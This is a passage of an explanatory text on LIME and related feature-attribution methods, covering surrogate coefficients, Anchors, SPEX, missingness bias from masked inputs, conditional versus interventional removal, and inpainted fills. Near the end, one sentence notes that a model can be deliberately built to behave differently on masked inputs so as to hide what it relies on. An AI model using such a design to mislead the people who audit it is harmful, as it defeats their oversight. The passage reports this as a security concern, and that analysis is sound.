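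| ImageNet challenge | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 |
| | DenseNet121 | 0.42 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three patches out of five. For images with 60 patches, random choice would give about 0.05, so the agreement is well above chance even for InceptionV3. Larger networks may be less linear, which could explain part of the decline from top to bottom. But the lower rows also involve larger and more complicated photographs, and random error in LIME's ranking lowers the index too.

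Agreement between LIME and integrated gradients does not prove that either list of patches is right. Both methods use the same replacement image, so if it fills each patch with its mean colour, both can miss a classifier's response to average colour. The comparison fails for a random forest because its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients then give every patch a score of zero, while LIME may still find large effects.

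### The same calculations for text

LIME's text sampling varies the number of missing words, and this changes the formula. A copy that keeps a given word is on average a fuller copy, so its output may be higher for reasons that have nothing to do with that word. Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for a long text and a large bandwidth, the coefficient of word $j$ is approximately proportional to

$$E[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d} \sum_{k \neq j} E[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}].$$

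The comparison is with copies that keep some other word, which are equally full on average. (The constant of proportionality works out at 3.)

If a classifier needs $p$ particular words, each gets about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)},$$

or 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one to four words. For images the values were 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. By additivity, the coefficients are again the same if any one of the words is enough, because "either $a$ or $b$" equals $a + b - ab$, and for two words this gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

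Mardaoui and Garreau's own example is a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Written with binary features, this is

$$z_1 + (1 - z_1)\,z_2 z_3 = z_1 + z_2 z_3 - z_1 z_2 z_3.$$

The three terms contribute 1, 0.5 and −0.3 to the coefficients of the words in them, so "food" gets about 0.7, and "about" and "everything" get about 0.2 each. In a long review, all other words get coefficients close to zero. LIME picks out the right words in a sensible order, but a reader could not tell from these coefficients that "about" matters only together with "everything" and only when "food" is missing.

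For a linear classifier on TF-IDF values, the earlier rule that a word's coefficient is its weight times its TF-IDF value leaves out a constant factor, which Mardaoui and Garreau put at about 1.36. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting other words raises the TF-IDF values of those that remain. They derived 1.36 for a large bandwidth, where the proximity weights have no effect, and were surprised that it also matched experiments at the default bandwidth. Their derivation replaces an average of square roots with the square root of the average. Calculated directly for a long text of equally important words, the factor is 1.6 without proximity weights and roughly 1.3 with the default weights. The match therefore seems to come from two errors that nearly cancel, one from the square-root approximation and one from ignoring the proximity weights. The factor is about the same for all words, so it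 does not change their ranking.

### Keeping only a few coefficients

Some alternatives to the plain linear fit aim for a shorter explanation, and others aim to describe how features combine. The Lasso, which the original LIME used to choose its features, shortens the explanation by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. When coin tosses decide which features each sample keeps and all samples have equal weight, the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets those that would cross zero to exactly zero.

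A penalty that shrinks small coefficients to zero removes noise, but it can also remove evidence that is spread across several features. If a classifier needs four patches together, each has a coefficient of 0.125, and a penalty that shrinks each coefficient by 0.15 sets all four to zero, even though they are the only patches the classifier uses. In the negation example, the penalty removes "bad" first.

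Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (*ProxySPEX*, 2025) measured the Lasso's $R^2$ on film reviews, question-answering tasks and captioned images. The Lasso fitted the models' outputs far better than SHAP, whose $R^2$ was negative in earlier tests on such tasks (KernelSHAP chooses its coefficients to fit nearly full and nearly empty inputs, not random ones). But the Lasso's fit levelled off as the number of queries grew, as one would expect if much of the remaining variation comes from interactions.

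### Trees with several outputs

LIMEtree, the method of Sokol and Flach, fits one regression tree to the outputs for several classes at once. Each split tests whether one patch is present, and each leaf holds the average probabilities of the perturbed inputs that reach it. The algorithm starts with a single split and allows more until the error reaches a level set by the user. Because the tree's predictions are averages of probabilities, they stay between 0 and 1, whereas the linear surrogate above predicted 1.25 for an intact image. The shared tree also lets a user ask which patch changes the prediction from "tennis ball" to another class, without comparing separate surrogates that may be inconsistent.

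Sokol and Flach then correct each leaf's prediction. They construct the image that reaches the leaf with the fewest patches covered, run the classifier on it, and replace the leaf's average with the output. They prove that explanations read from the tree's structure then have "perfect fidelity", provided that binary vectors and images correspond one to one. Filling covered patches with random values would violate this condition, because the same vector could produce many images.

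The guarantee covers fewer images than its name implies. The dog photograph has 11 patches, so a tree with two levels of questions has four leaves, each standing for 512 of the 2,048 possible images. The corrected value is exact for one image in each leaf and may be far off for the other 511. It is still useful for a statement such as "with these two patches covered, the probability would be 9%", because the classifier has been run on that image.

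### Rules instead of numbers

Anchors, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2018, looks for a short list of words that is enough to keep the classifier's decision, instead of giving each word a number. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) describes the default procedure for text, which keeps the words on the list and gives each remaining word a 50% chance of being replaced by the placeholder UNK. The list's precision is the share of these altered texts for which the predicted class stays the same. The algorithm searches for the shortest list with a precision of at least 0.95.

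For one restaurant review that praised the food and called the service "not bad", the rule was {great, not, bad, fine}. The prediction stayed positive in 97% of the copies that kept these four words, and 12% of all reviews in the collection contained all four. The rule includes "bad", which a linear surrogate might well have scored near zero. Rules also distinguish the two detectors that LIME does not distinguish. The rule must list both patches if both are necessary, because keeping one gives a precision of only 0.5, but it lists just one if either suffices.

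The precision threshold can make a rule omit a word that the classifier needs. Lopardo and colleagues analyse a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "very" and "good". When "very" occurs five times, a copy of the review has a $1/2^5$ chance, or about 3%, of losing all five. The rule {good} then has a precision of 97%, which meets the threshold, so "very" is left out. With four occurrences, the chance is 6%. The precision of {good} falls to about 94%, just below the threshold, and the rule lists both words. They observed the same switch in 100 runs of the standard software.

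Another difficulty is that when the classifier is confident, many different short lists of words pass the threshold, and the software picks one more or less at random. For a linear classifier, theory predicts that the list contains the words with the largest weights, adjusted for how rare each word is. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap with this prediction was 0.35 for all positive reviews, but 0.80 for those the classifier gave a probability below 0.75.

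### Searching for interactions

A linear surrogate could simply include a coefficient for every pair of features. With 1,000 words, however, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX avoids going through them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that these involve few features. Kang and colleagues write the classifier's output as a sum over sets $T$ of features:

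$$f(x_z) = \sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{\text{number of features in } T \text{ that } z \text{ keeps}}.$$

This is a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones. For a single feature, the large-bandwidth LIME coefficient is $-2F$. In the negation example, $F$ is −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.2 for the pair. The squares of these values sum to the variance of the output, with 36% from "not" and 64% from the pair. The linear surrogate, which has no pair term, therefore had an $R^2$ of only 0.36.

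SPEX finds the large terms in three steps.

1. Query the classifier on a designed collection of copies, chosen so that the unknown terms $F(T)$ fall into a few hundred groups and only the sum of each group is measurable. If few terms are large, many groups contain just one of them.
2. Repeat the queries with certain features switched over. The sum of a group then changes sign depending on which features its large term involves, and the pattern of signs identifies the set, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.
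3. Subtract the terms found so far and repeat until nothing more turns up.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identified the pair as a double negative. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than such methods. Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, but they did not test this by rewording the puzzle.

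The main drawback is the number of queries, about 20,000 for an input with 100 features. ProxySPEX reaches the same $R^2$ with about a tenth as many. It queries the model on random copies of the input and fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It then converts the trees exactly into Fourier terms and keeps the largest; about 200 were enough. Butler and colleagues report an $R^2$ roughly 15% to 25% higher than the Lasso's. Their experiments used 4,096 to 16,384 queries for a 256-word review, while LIME's default is 5,000.

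The trees work well because the parts of an important combination of features are usually important too. Butler and colleagues examined 20 inputs from two tasks and found that when a set of features was among the most important terms, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one feature from it were too. A tree can therefore split on one feature first and find the features it interacts with in later splits. If two words mattered only in combination and had no average effect of their own, there would be no basis for choosing either one for the first split. In simulations, the trees did perform worse on functions of this kind.

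Two hundred terms are also far more than a person can take in, and both groups admit that interactions are harder to read than single scores. Showing only the largest few brings back some of the error the method was meant to remove. The improvement in $R^2$ was measured on random copies of the review with about half of their words masked, so some of the interactions may not affect the model's output on the intact review.

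## The argument that unrealistic inputs mislead the explanation

LIME fits its surrogate mostly to photographs full of flat patches and to texts with many of their words missing, and hardly anyone will submit such inputs to the classifier in practice. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, object that a classifier's responses to black or grey patches show only how it reacts to black or grey patches. Spelled out, the objection has four steps:

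1. Removing random parts of an input produces copies unlike real inputs.
2. On these copies the classifier responds to the artefact (the black patch, the mask token, the broken sentence) as well as to the missing content.
3. LIME fits the surrogate almost entirely to such responses.
4. The coefficients can therefore misstate what the classifier relies on in real inputs.

Each step could fail on its own, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

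### How unusual the copies are

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) counts an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution that supplied the training data. A photograph with thirty black patches nearly always qualifies, but removing part of an input does not always make it out-of-distribution. Brain scans have black backgrounds, so blackening a corner of one may change nothing. Deleting "not" from "The film is not bad" leaves an ordinary review. Some training procedures also cover parts of the images, so the resulting networks have been trained on similar gaps.

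A classifier may respond normally to an unusual input. If one corner of a picture is covered, it might classify the picture from the rest, as a person would. The objection depends mostly on whether classifiers do this.

### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed words from inputs until almost nothing was left. At each step they removed one of the words that mattered least to the model's output, and they stopped when any further removal would have changed the prediction. They did this for SQuAD (answering questions about a paragraph), VQA (answering questions about a picture) and SNLI (deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither). They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

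On average, 2.3 words remained for both SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 for SNLI. When a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was reduced to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right. The table shows the workers' accuracy in percent or, for SQuAD, a score for overlap with the correct answer.

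| Task | Whole input | Shortened input | Shortened input, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |

In most rows people could no longer find the answer, although the model's predictions had not changed. The last column shows results after a remedy in which Feng and colleagues continued training the models on whole inputs, but also rewarded them for being as uncertain as possible on the shortened ones. Accuracy on whole inputs hardly changed. The models now needed more words to keep a prediction (5.0 instead of 2.3 on SQuAD), and people did better with those words in every row except the last. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect.

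The experiment is indirect evidence about LIME. LIME removes words at random, whereas Feng and colleagues searched for shortened inputs that kept the model's prediction, and such inputs are probably rare among random copies. Some of them also contain more evidence than they seem to. For example, if the picture shows a yellow flower, "flower?" is enough to guess that the answer is "yellow". The experiment does establish that a model's confidence can stay high after the removal of words a person would need. A surrogate fitted to such outputs will give those words small coefficients.

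### Black patches and crossword puzzles

Images often have the opposite problem, where the output collapses although most of the content is still visible. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term "missingness bias" for errors that come from the covered regions rather than from what remains. They compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 squares.

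A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image and needs a value for every pixel, so Jain and colleagues painted the removed squares black. A vision transformer turns each square into a token with a code for its position, then processes the tokens as a set, which can have any size. For the transformer, Jain and colleagues could therefore drop the tokens of the removed squares without replacing them. The remaining tokens kept their position codes.

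When parts of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. When half the squares were removed at random, its predictions for the whole collection were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a field of black squares slightly resembles. Removing the least prominent squares first also changed many predictions, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of ResNet-50's changed predictions had little to do with the original class. The transformer's predictions usually stayed the same or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

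The pattern held for other fills, including the average colour of the collection, random colours and noise. Blurring the removed squares reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the objects in completely blurred pictures. Larger squares also weakened the effect. When they painted squares black for the transformer too, it did better than ResNet-50 but worse than when they dropped the tokens, so its advantage comes partly from the architecture and partly from how they removed the squares.

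The transformer's results also show that an input can be out-of-distribution without distorting the output much, so the second step of the argument does not follow from the first. A standard vision transformer receives a full set of tokens throughout its training, so a photograph with half its tokens missing is as unfamiliar to it as black squares are to ResNet-50, yet the missing tokens caused little distortion in its output.

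Dropping tokens requires access to the network's internals and works only for transformers. The size of the bias in ResNet-50 may also depend on how the network was trained. Jain and colleagues varied the training data only with random crops and mirror images, without CutMix, a common technique that pastes a piece of one picture into another. A network trained with CutMix might be less affected by covered squares.

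### Training on inputs with missing parts

A more general remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out, and its predictions became far more stable when squares were missing. Such training made little difference to the transformer with dropped tokens.

Hase and colleagues studied the same remedy for text. They first measured how much each kind of replacement lowers accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each, on SNLI and on film reviews, and then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They compared five replacements: hiding the tokens from the network's attention mechanism, inserting mask tokens, deleting the tokens, setting their embeddings to zero, and averaging the output over words that a language model suggests for the gaps. The same tokens were missing each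 time, so any difference in accuracy must come from the choice of replacement.

The two options that lowered accuracy least were hiding the tokens and inserting mask tokens. The better of the two beat the third-best option by up to 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Deletion, which LIME uses by default, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than hiding did. Zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it is the only one that produces complete sentences. Perhaps the suggested words often changed the meaning of the text, in which case accuracy would be an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

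Hase and colleagues' remedy, which they call counterfactual training, was to add a second copy of every text to each batch of training data. The copy kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and had the same label as the original. BERT's accuracy on incomplete SNLI inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

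Hase and colleagues agree with Feng and colleagues that classifiers respond wrongly to incomplete inputs, but they disagree about the right response. When most words are missing, Feng and colleagues wanted a model to be uncertain, whereas Hase and colleagues trained it to give the original label if it can.

Retraining also produces a different classifier, and Jain and colleagues warn that its explanations may not hold for the original. This matters if the retrained classifier only stands in for the original, but not if it replaces the original in use.

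### A test on medical classifiers

All these experiments are several years old. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) ran a more recent test in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, using a vision transformer (ViT-B16) on medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on tables of patient data. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and the vision transformer's design from 2020, so even these are not the newest models.

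In their example, the transformer correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When black patches cover unrelated parts of the scan, it returns "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. So the architecture that did well on ImageNet photographs does not always protect against the bias, at least when the removed patches are black.

Sridhar and colleagues use a measure that compares how often the classifier predicts each class. If $p(c)$ is the share of intact inputs for which it predicts class $c$, and $p'(c)$ the share of masked inputs, the missingness bias is

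$$\sum_c p'(c)\,\log\frac{p'(c)}{p(c)}.$$

The sum is zero if masking does not change the shares. If a classifier predicts "tumour" for half of the intact scans but only a tenth of the masked ones, the sum is $0.1 \log 0.2 + 0.9 \log 1.8 \approx 0.37$. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a patch that covers the tumour removes the evidence for it. But the shift towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues kept the patches away from the centre of the scan, where tumours are most likely.

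Their remedy, MCal, corrects the classifier's output without changing the classifier. It takes the logits, the scores that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities, multiplies them by a matrix and adds a vector. For four classes, the matrix and vector contain only 20 numbers in total. Training adjusts these numbers so that the corrected prediction on a masked copy matches the original prediction on the intact input as often as possible. Corrections tailored to the share of missing features worked better than one correction for all copies. MCal reduced the bias in images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values seemed to increase the bias on two of the three tables. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial problem with the model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in the model.

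They also report better LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans after the correction, but the score they used can improve even if the ranking of the patches stays the same. It measures how much confidence the classifier keeps when only the highest-ranked patches remain, and MCal's training restores confidence on masked copies. In the simplest case, the correction multiplies the log-odds of a class by one constant and adds another. The coefficients of a surrogate fitted to the log-odds then all change by the same factor, so the ranking of the patches does not change.

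### From distorted outputs to distorted coefficients

For images, LIME almost certainly fits the surrogate to such responses. It randomly covers about half of the patches, twice the share at which ResNet-50's predictions stopped reflecting the image, though that result came from smaller patches than LIME normally uses. The claim is weaker for texts, because a fair number of the copies lack only a few words.

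Distorted outputs need not produce distorted coefficients, however. Suppose that the output on a masked copy is the sum of two parts,

$$f(x_z) = c(z) + a(z),$$

where $c(z)$ is what the classifier would return if the missing patches were simply absent, and $a(z)$ is the effect of the black paint. Because explanations of sums add up, each coefficient is the coefficient for $c$ plus the coefficient for $a$. If black patches lower the output by 0.2 however many there are, nearly all copies share the loss and it disappears into the constant $w_0$. The coefficients change only if the loss depends on which patches are black, or on how many.

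The following table works this out for an invented photograph with three patches and a classifier that needs only the dog.

| Effect of the black paint | Dog | Snow | Dark trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| each black patch lowers the output by 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the loss grows with contrast (0.1 for the dog, 0.2 for the snow, 0 for the trees) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

A uniform loss per patch raises all coefficients equally. Their ranking doesn't change, but patches that play no role now appear to support the class. If the loss depends on contrast, the coefficients of bright patches increase more than those of dark ones, and a user will conclude that the classifier partly relies on snow. The surrogate fits perfectly in all three rows, so a user can't detect these errors from $R^2$.

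Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked squares for every pair of colours. The rankings agreed little more than random ones would. If the coefficients reflected only the missing content, the colour should not matter. But with 196 squares and 1,000 copies, random error alone changes the ranking a good deal from run to run, as it did on the scanned documents. Comparing two runs with the same colour would show how much of the disagreement comes from this error.

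They also removed the highest-ranked squares and counted how many predictions changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's ranking did no better than a random one. For the transformer, the ranking LIME produced for that model worked best, followed by its ranking for a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. Once ResNet-50 had been retrained with blacked-out squares, its own ranking also beat the others. But this test also removes squares by blacking them out, so the failure on the original ResNet-50 may be due to the test as much as to the explanations.

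Lindl and colleagues give an example in which no simple fill works. InceptionV3 labelled a photograph "band-aid", and they ran LIME with eight fills, including black, the patch's own average colour and the average colour of its neighbours. None of the eight explanations ranked the patch with the band-aid first. The evidence that this patch matters most comes from the network's gradients, which are only a rough guide. They mention two general reasons for such failures: the fill can resemble the original patch, and the patch's outline can reveal its content. Both are familiar ways for information about the patch to remain in the image. This is a different fault from the classifier reacting to the unrealistic black fill itself, but it misleads the user just as much.

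The cleanest demonstration uses points in a plane instead of images. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points and fitted linear surrogates around 50 test points. They first drew samples evenly from a small square around each test point, then gradually moved them closer to the distribution of the real data. As the samples became more realistic, the surrogate's coefficients approached those of a surrogate fitted to real data. Kleinlein and colleagues admit that this may seem trivial, but it confirms that the choice of samples affects the coefficients even without artefacts such as black patches. However, the test treats the surrogate fitted to real data as correct, which a defender of LIME can question.

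### What the function computes

The strongest defence of LIME is that an explanation of a classifier should describe the function it computes, and that the most direct way to learn about a function is to change an input and observe the output. On this view nothing corresponds to $c(z)$ above, because a classifier has only one output for the photograph with black patches. It has no second output that it "would" give if the patches were absent and nothing took their place.

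Hase and colleagues accept much of this. They write that when a particular trained model loses confidence after some features are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. A model that had learned to handle masked inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about a question that asked where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised. Removing "Broncos" barely changed the model's confidence, so an explanation that removes one word at a time would not highlight the word. They consider that explanation correct and attribute the problem to the model, which did not rely on a word it needed to answer the question.

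Hase and colleagues object to explanations based on masked inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the only word leaves a mask token, which never occurred in this training, so the output for it depends largely on the model's initial weights and other settings. As an invented example, suppose two training runs with different seeds both return 0.95 for "good" and 0.05 for "bad", but one returns 0.3 for the mask token and the other 0.7. The importance of "good" is $0.95 - 0.3 = 0.65$ in the first run and $0.95 - 0.7 = 0.25$ in the second. The runs agree on both words, yet "good" seems more than twice as important in the first.

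A defender can reply that the two functions really do differ at the mask token. Whether that difference belongs in an explanation depends on what the user wants to know.

### Two features that are always equal

Researchers describe this choice as one between being true to the model and true to the data. The two options correspond to two ways of removing a feature. Let $S$ be the set of features that stay and $x_S$ their values.

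- Interventional removal keeps $x_S$ and replaces the other features without regard to it, for example with values drawn independently from the data. The output is the average of $f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})$ over these draws.
- Conditional removal fills in only what occurs together with $x_S$ in the data. The output is $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average over all real inputs that share the kept values.

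The two averages are the same if the features are statistically independent. They differ when some features carry information about others, as neighbouring patches of a photograph nearly always do. LIME's usual fills are an extreme form of the interventional approach, because they replace a patch in the same way whatever surrounds it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) calls the choice between such approaches a causal problem in its subtitle.

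The word "causal" fits because an intervention sets a value from outside, regardless of how that value normally arises. By the time *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* appeared, SHAP had already made the question urgent, because software that computes Shapley values has to remove features in one of the two ways.

A case with two features shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, that both are 1 or −1 equally often, and that the classifier is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. It never uses $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), the two kinds of removal give these outputs:

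| Features kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| only $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| only $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the third row. If $x_1$ is drawn independently, it is 1 or −1 equally often and the output averages 0. If it has to match $x_2 = 1$, it is always 1. A linear surrogate with equal weights has coefficients (1, 0) for interventional removal and (1/2, 1/2) for conditional removal, and the Shapley values equal these coefficients in both cases. Under conditional removal, the classifier looks like the detector for which either of two patches is enough.

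Interventional removal correctly identifies which feature the program reads, but to do so it has to evaluate $f$ at (−1, 1), an input that never occurs. Conditional removal measures how much knowing a feature tells us about the classifier's output on real data. Here $x_2$ tells us everything about the output, so it gets as much credit as $x_1$.

The difference matters when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Ademi and colleagues mention copyright tags on photographs of horses. If every horse photograph had such a tag and no other photograph did, a classifier could rely on the tag alone, and conditional removal would still give half the credit to the horse. An engineer who saw that explanation might keep a classifier that fails on horses without tags. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which replaces LIME's fills with realistic variations, explains the model and the data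 distribution together.

Training on incomplete inputs also moves a classifier towards the conditional answer. If it has to predict the label when $x_1$ is missing, it will learn to use $x_2$. Either feature is then enough to predict the label, so even an explanation that masks features will give the credits (1/2, 1/2). Hase and colleagues' remedy can therefore change which features a classifier uses, as well as make its responses to masks more sensible.

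*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third view, in which changing one feature may change another in the real world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal to 1, and the credits are (1/2, 1/2). If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$ or the output, and the credits are (1, 0). The data are the same in both cases, so somebody has to supply the causal direction, which is rarely clear for patches of a photograph.

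### Two classifiers that agree on every real photograph

Now take two classifiers for "dog", A and B, and assume that real photographs never contain completely black patches. On every real photograph both return 0.9 if there is a dog and 0.1 if there is none. They differ only when part of the image is black. A still looks for the dog, but B then returns 0.9 if it finds snow and 0.1 otherwise. For a photograph of a dog in the snow, LIME with black replacement records these outputs:

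| Patches kept | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| dog and snow | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only dog | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| only snow | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The surrogate for A gives the dog a coefficient of 0.8 and the snow 0, and the surrogate for B gives the reverse. Both surrogates fit perfectly, and more queries would not change either one. Yet B returns 0.1 for every real photograph of snow without a dog, so a user who concludes that B mistakes snow for dogs is wrong about every photograph B will be used on.

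The explanation is entirely correct about how B treats images with black patches. Conditional removal uses only real photographs, on which A and B agree, so it would give them identical explanations. Those explanations would be right about how both classifiers behave in use, but they could never reveal that A and B are different programs.

Knowing that a model behaves differently on masked inputs is useful if the model may later receive damaged or censored pictures. This difference also matters for security because, as Sridhar and colleagues note, someone can deliberately build a model that behaves this way to hide what it relies on.

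Interventions can show what A and B rely on in real photographs if each one changes a single part of the image and produces a picture that a camera could have taken. Both classifiers still return 0.9 when grass replaces the snow around the dog, because dogs on grass occur in real photographs. Both return 0.1 when more snow replaces the dog. This method works only if the parts can vary separately in real inputs. If two features are always equal in real inputs, testing which one the classifier uses requires unrealistic inputs.

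## Replacing removed parts with realistic content

A single explanation can require 1,000 realistic edits, such as replacing snow with grass, which is too many to make by hand. Several methods therefore make them with a generative model, a program that has learned from many images or texts to produce new ones. For images, this is usually an inpainting model, which fills a hole with content that fits its surroundings.

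### What a realistic fill estimates

A gap in a photograph rarely has only one plausible content. Conditional removal averages the classifier's output over all of them:

$$\bar f(z) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{kept parts})\; f(\text{kept parts with } c \text{ in the gap}).$$

Here $p(c \mid \text{kept parts})$ is how often the content $c$ appears in real images that contain the kept parts. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) treats this average as the classifier's output when a region is missing, and uses a generative model to approximate the probabilities.

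Suppose a photograph of a cat on a sofa is missing the patch with the cat. The gap could contain a cushion (probability 0.6), a cat (0.3) or a dog (0.1), and the classifier's output for "cat" would be 0.05, 0.9 or 0.1 respectively. The average weighted by probability is 0.03 + 0.27 + 0.01 = 0.31. Removing the cat therefore lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.31, rather than to the 0.05 for a cushion, because the gap might still contain a cat.

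One random fill per copy is enough to fit a surrogate to such averages. The coefficients depend linearly on the recorded outputs, so the differences between fills add noise but cancel over many copies. But a generator that always paints the most likely content would put a cushion in the gap every time and produce 0.05, and more queries would not correct this. DeepFill and LaMa, the two inpainting networks that researchers have built into LIME, always return the same fill for the same image and hole, so the classifier's output reflects one plausible fill instead of an average over many.

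### FIDO and LIME-G

FIDO, a method by Chang and colleagues, searches for the smallest region of a photograph that keeps the class probability high when a generative model fills in everything else. It adjusts a separate removal probability for each pixel instead of fitting a surrogate. This requires the classifier's gradients and took about a minute per image. Chang and colleagues compared three simple fills and three learned or local ones on 1,971 ImageNet photographs. The strongest inpainting network left the smallest share of the highlighted area outside the labelled box around the object.

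Agarwal and Nguyen found a weakness in this set-up. When only the object is kept, the network must generate the background. DeepFill, the network used in both studies, was not trained for this, and it painted feathers and beaks into the backgrounds of bird photographs. When only the bird was missing, it filled the hole with convincing scenery. Random masks combine the two tasks, since a typical LIME copy lacks half of the bird and half of the background.

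Agarwal and Nguyen built the inpainting model DeepFill into LIME and called the result LIME-G. One of their examples shows why they wanted to replace LIME's grey fill. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, but greying out the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Inpainted fills often caused smaller drops.

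They also tested whether inpainting removes an object. They replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs using four different methods, then classified the results with InceptionV3.

| In place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| the original bird | 92.3% |
| a blurred version | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainted content | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Agarwal and Nguyen write that blurred or greyed-out objects are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones. Their figures support this for blur, but greyed-out objects are only 1.5 times as recognisable. Noise made objects even less recognisable than inpainting did, so a fill can score well on this test by destroying the object, whether or not the result is realistic. The 8.9% accuracy that remains after inpainting is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Either the surroundings reveal the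 species or the inpainted area still contains traces of the bird.

### LILI and the leftover edges

Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with LaMa, a newer inpainting network, and called their variant LILI. They chose LaMa over diffusion models, which produce better images, because LIME typically needs 1,000 fills per explanation. LaMa has 27 million parameters and uses Fourier transforms, which let each part of the fill depend on the whole image. Like all eight simple fills, LIME-G failed on the photograph labelled "band-aid", but LILI ranked the patch with the band-aid first.

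LaMa, a better inpainting network, created a new problem because it could restore objects that were meant to be removed. Quickshift's patches often miss a thin strip along the edge of an object. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa used such a strip to redraw the rose hips almost as they had been. The classifier remained confident, so an explanation based on such copies would suggest that the rose hips hardly mattered.

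LILI therefore widens each patch by $m$ pixels before it cuts the hole. The software does this once, in advance, and the hole in each copy is the union of the widened patches that are off. With $m = 8$, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background and the class probability fell sharply.

When a patch is off, the margin around it also removes pixels from neighbouring patches that are on. With an 8-pixel margin, 64% of the pixels in a square patch 40 pixels wide can be removed this way, compared with 28% for a 3-pixel margin. A patch's coefficient then partly measures the effect of its neighbours' pixels, which blurs the explanation most where patches are small.

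The margin also conflicts with the average that a realistic fill is supposed to estimate. More rose hips are plausible content for a gap on a rose bush branch, so a generator that redraws them is wrong only if the user wants to know how the classifier responds when there are none. Lindl and colleagues do want to know this, so they use the margin to push LaMa towards background.

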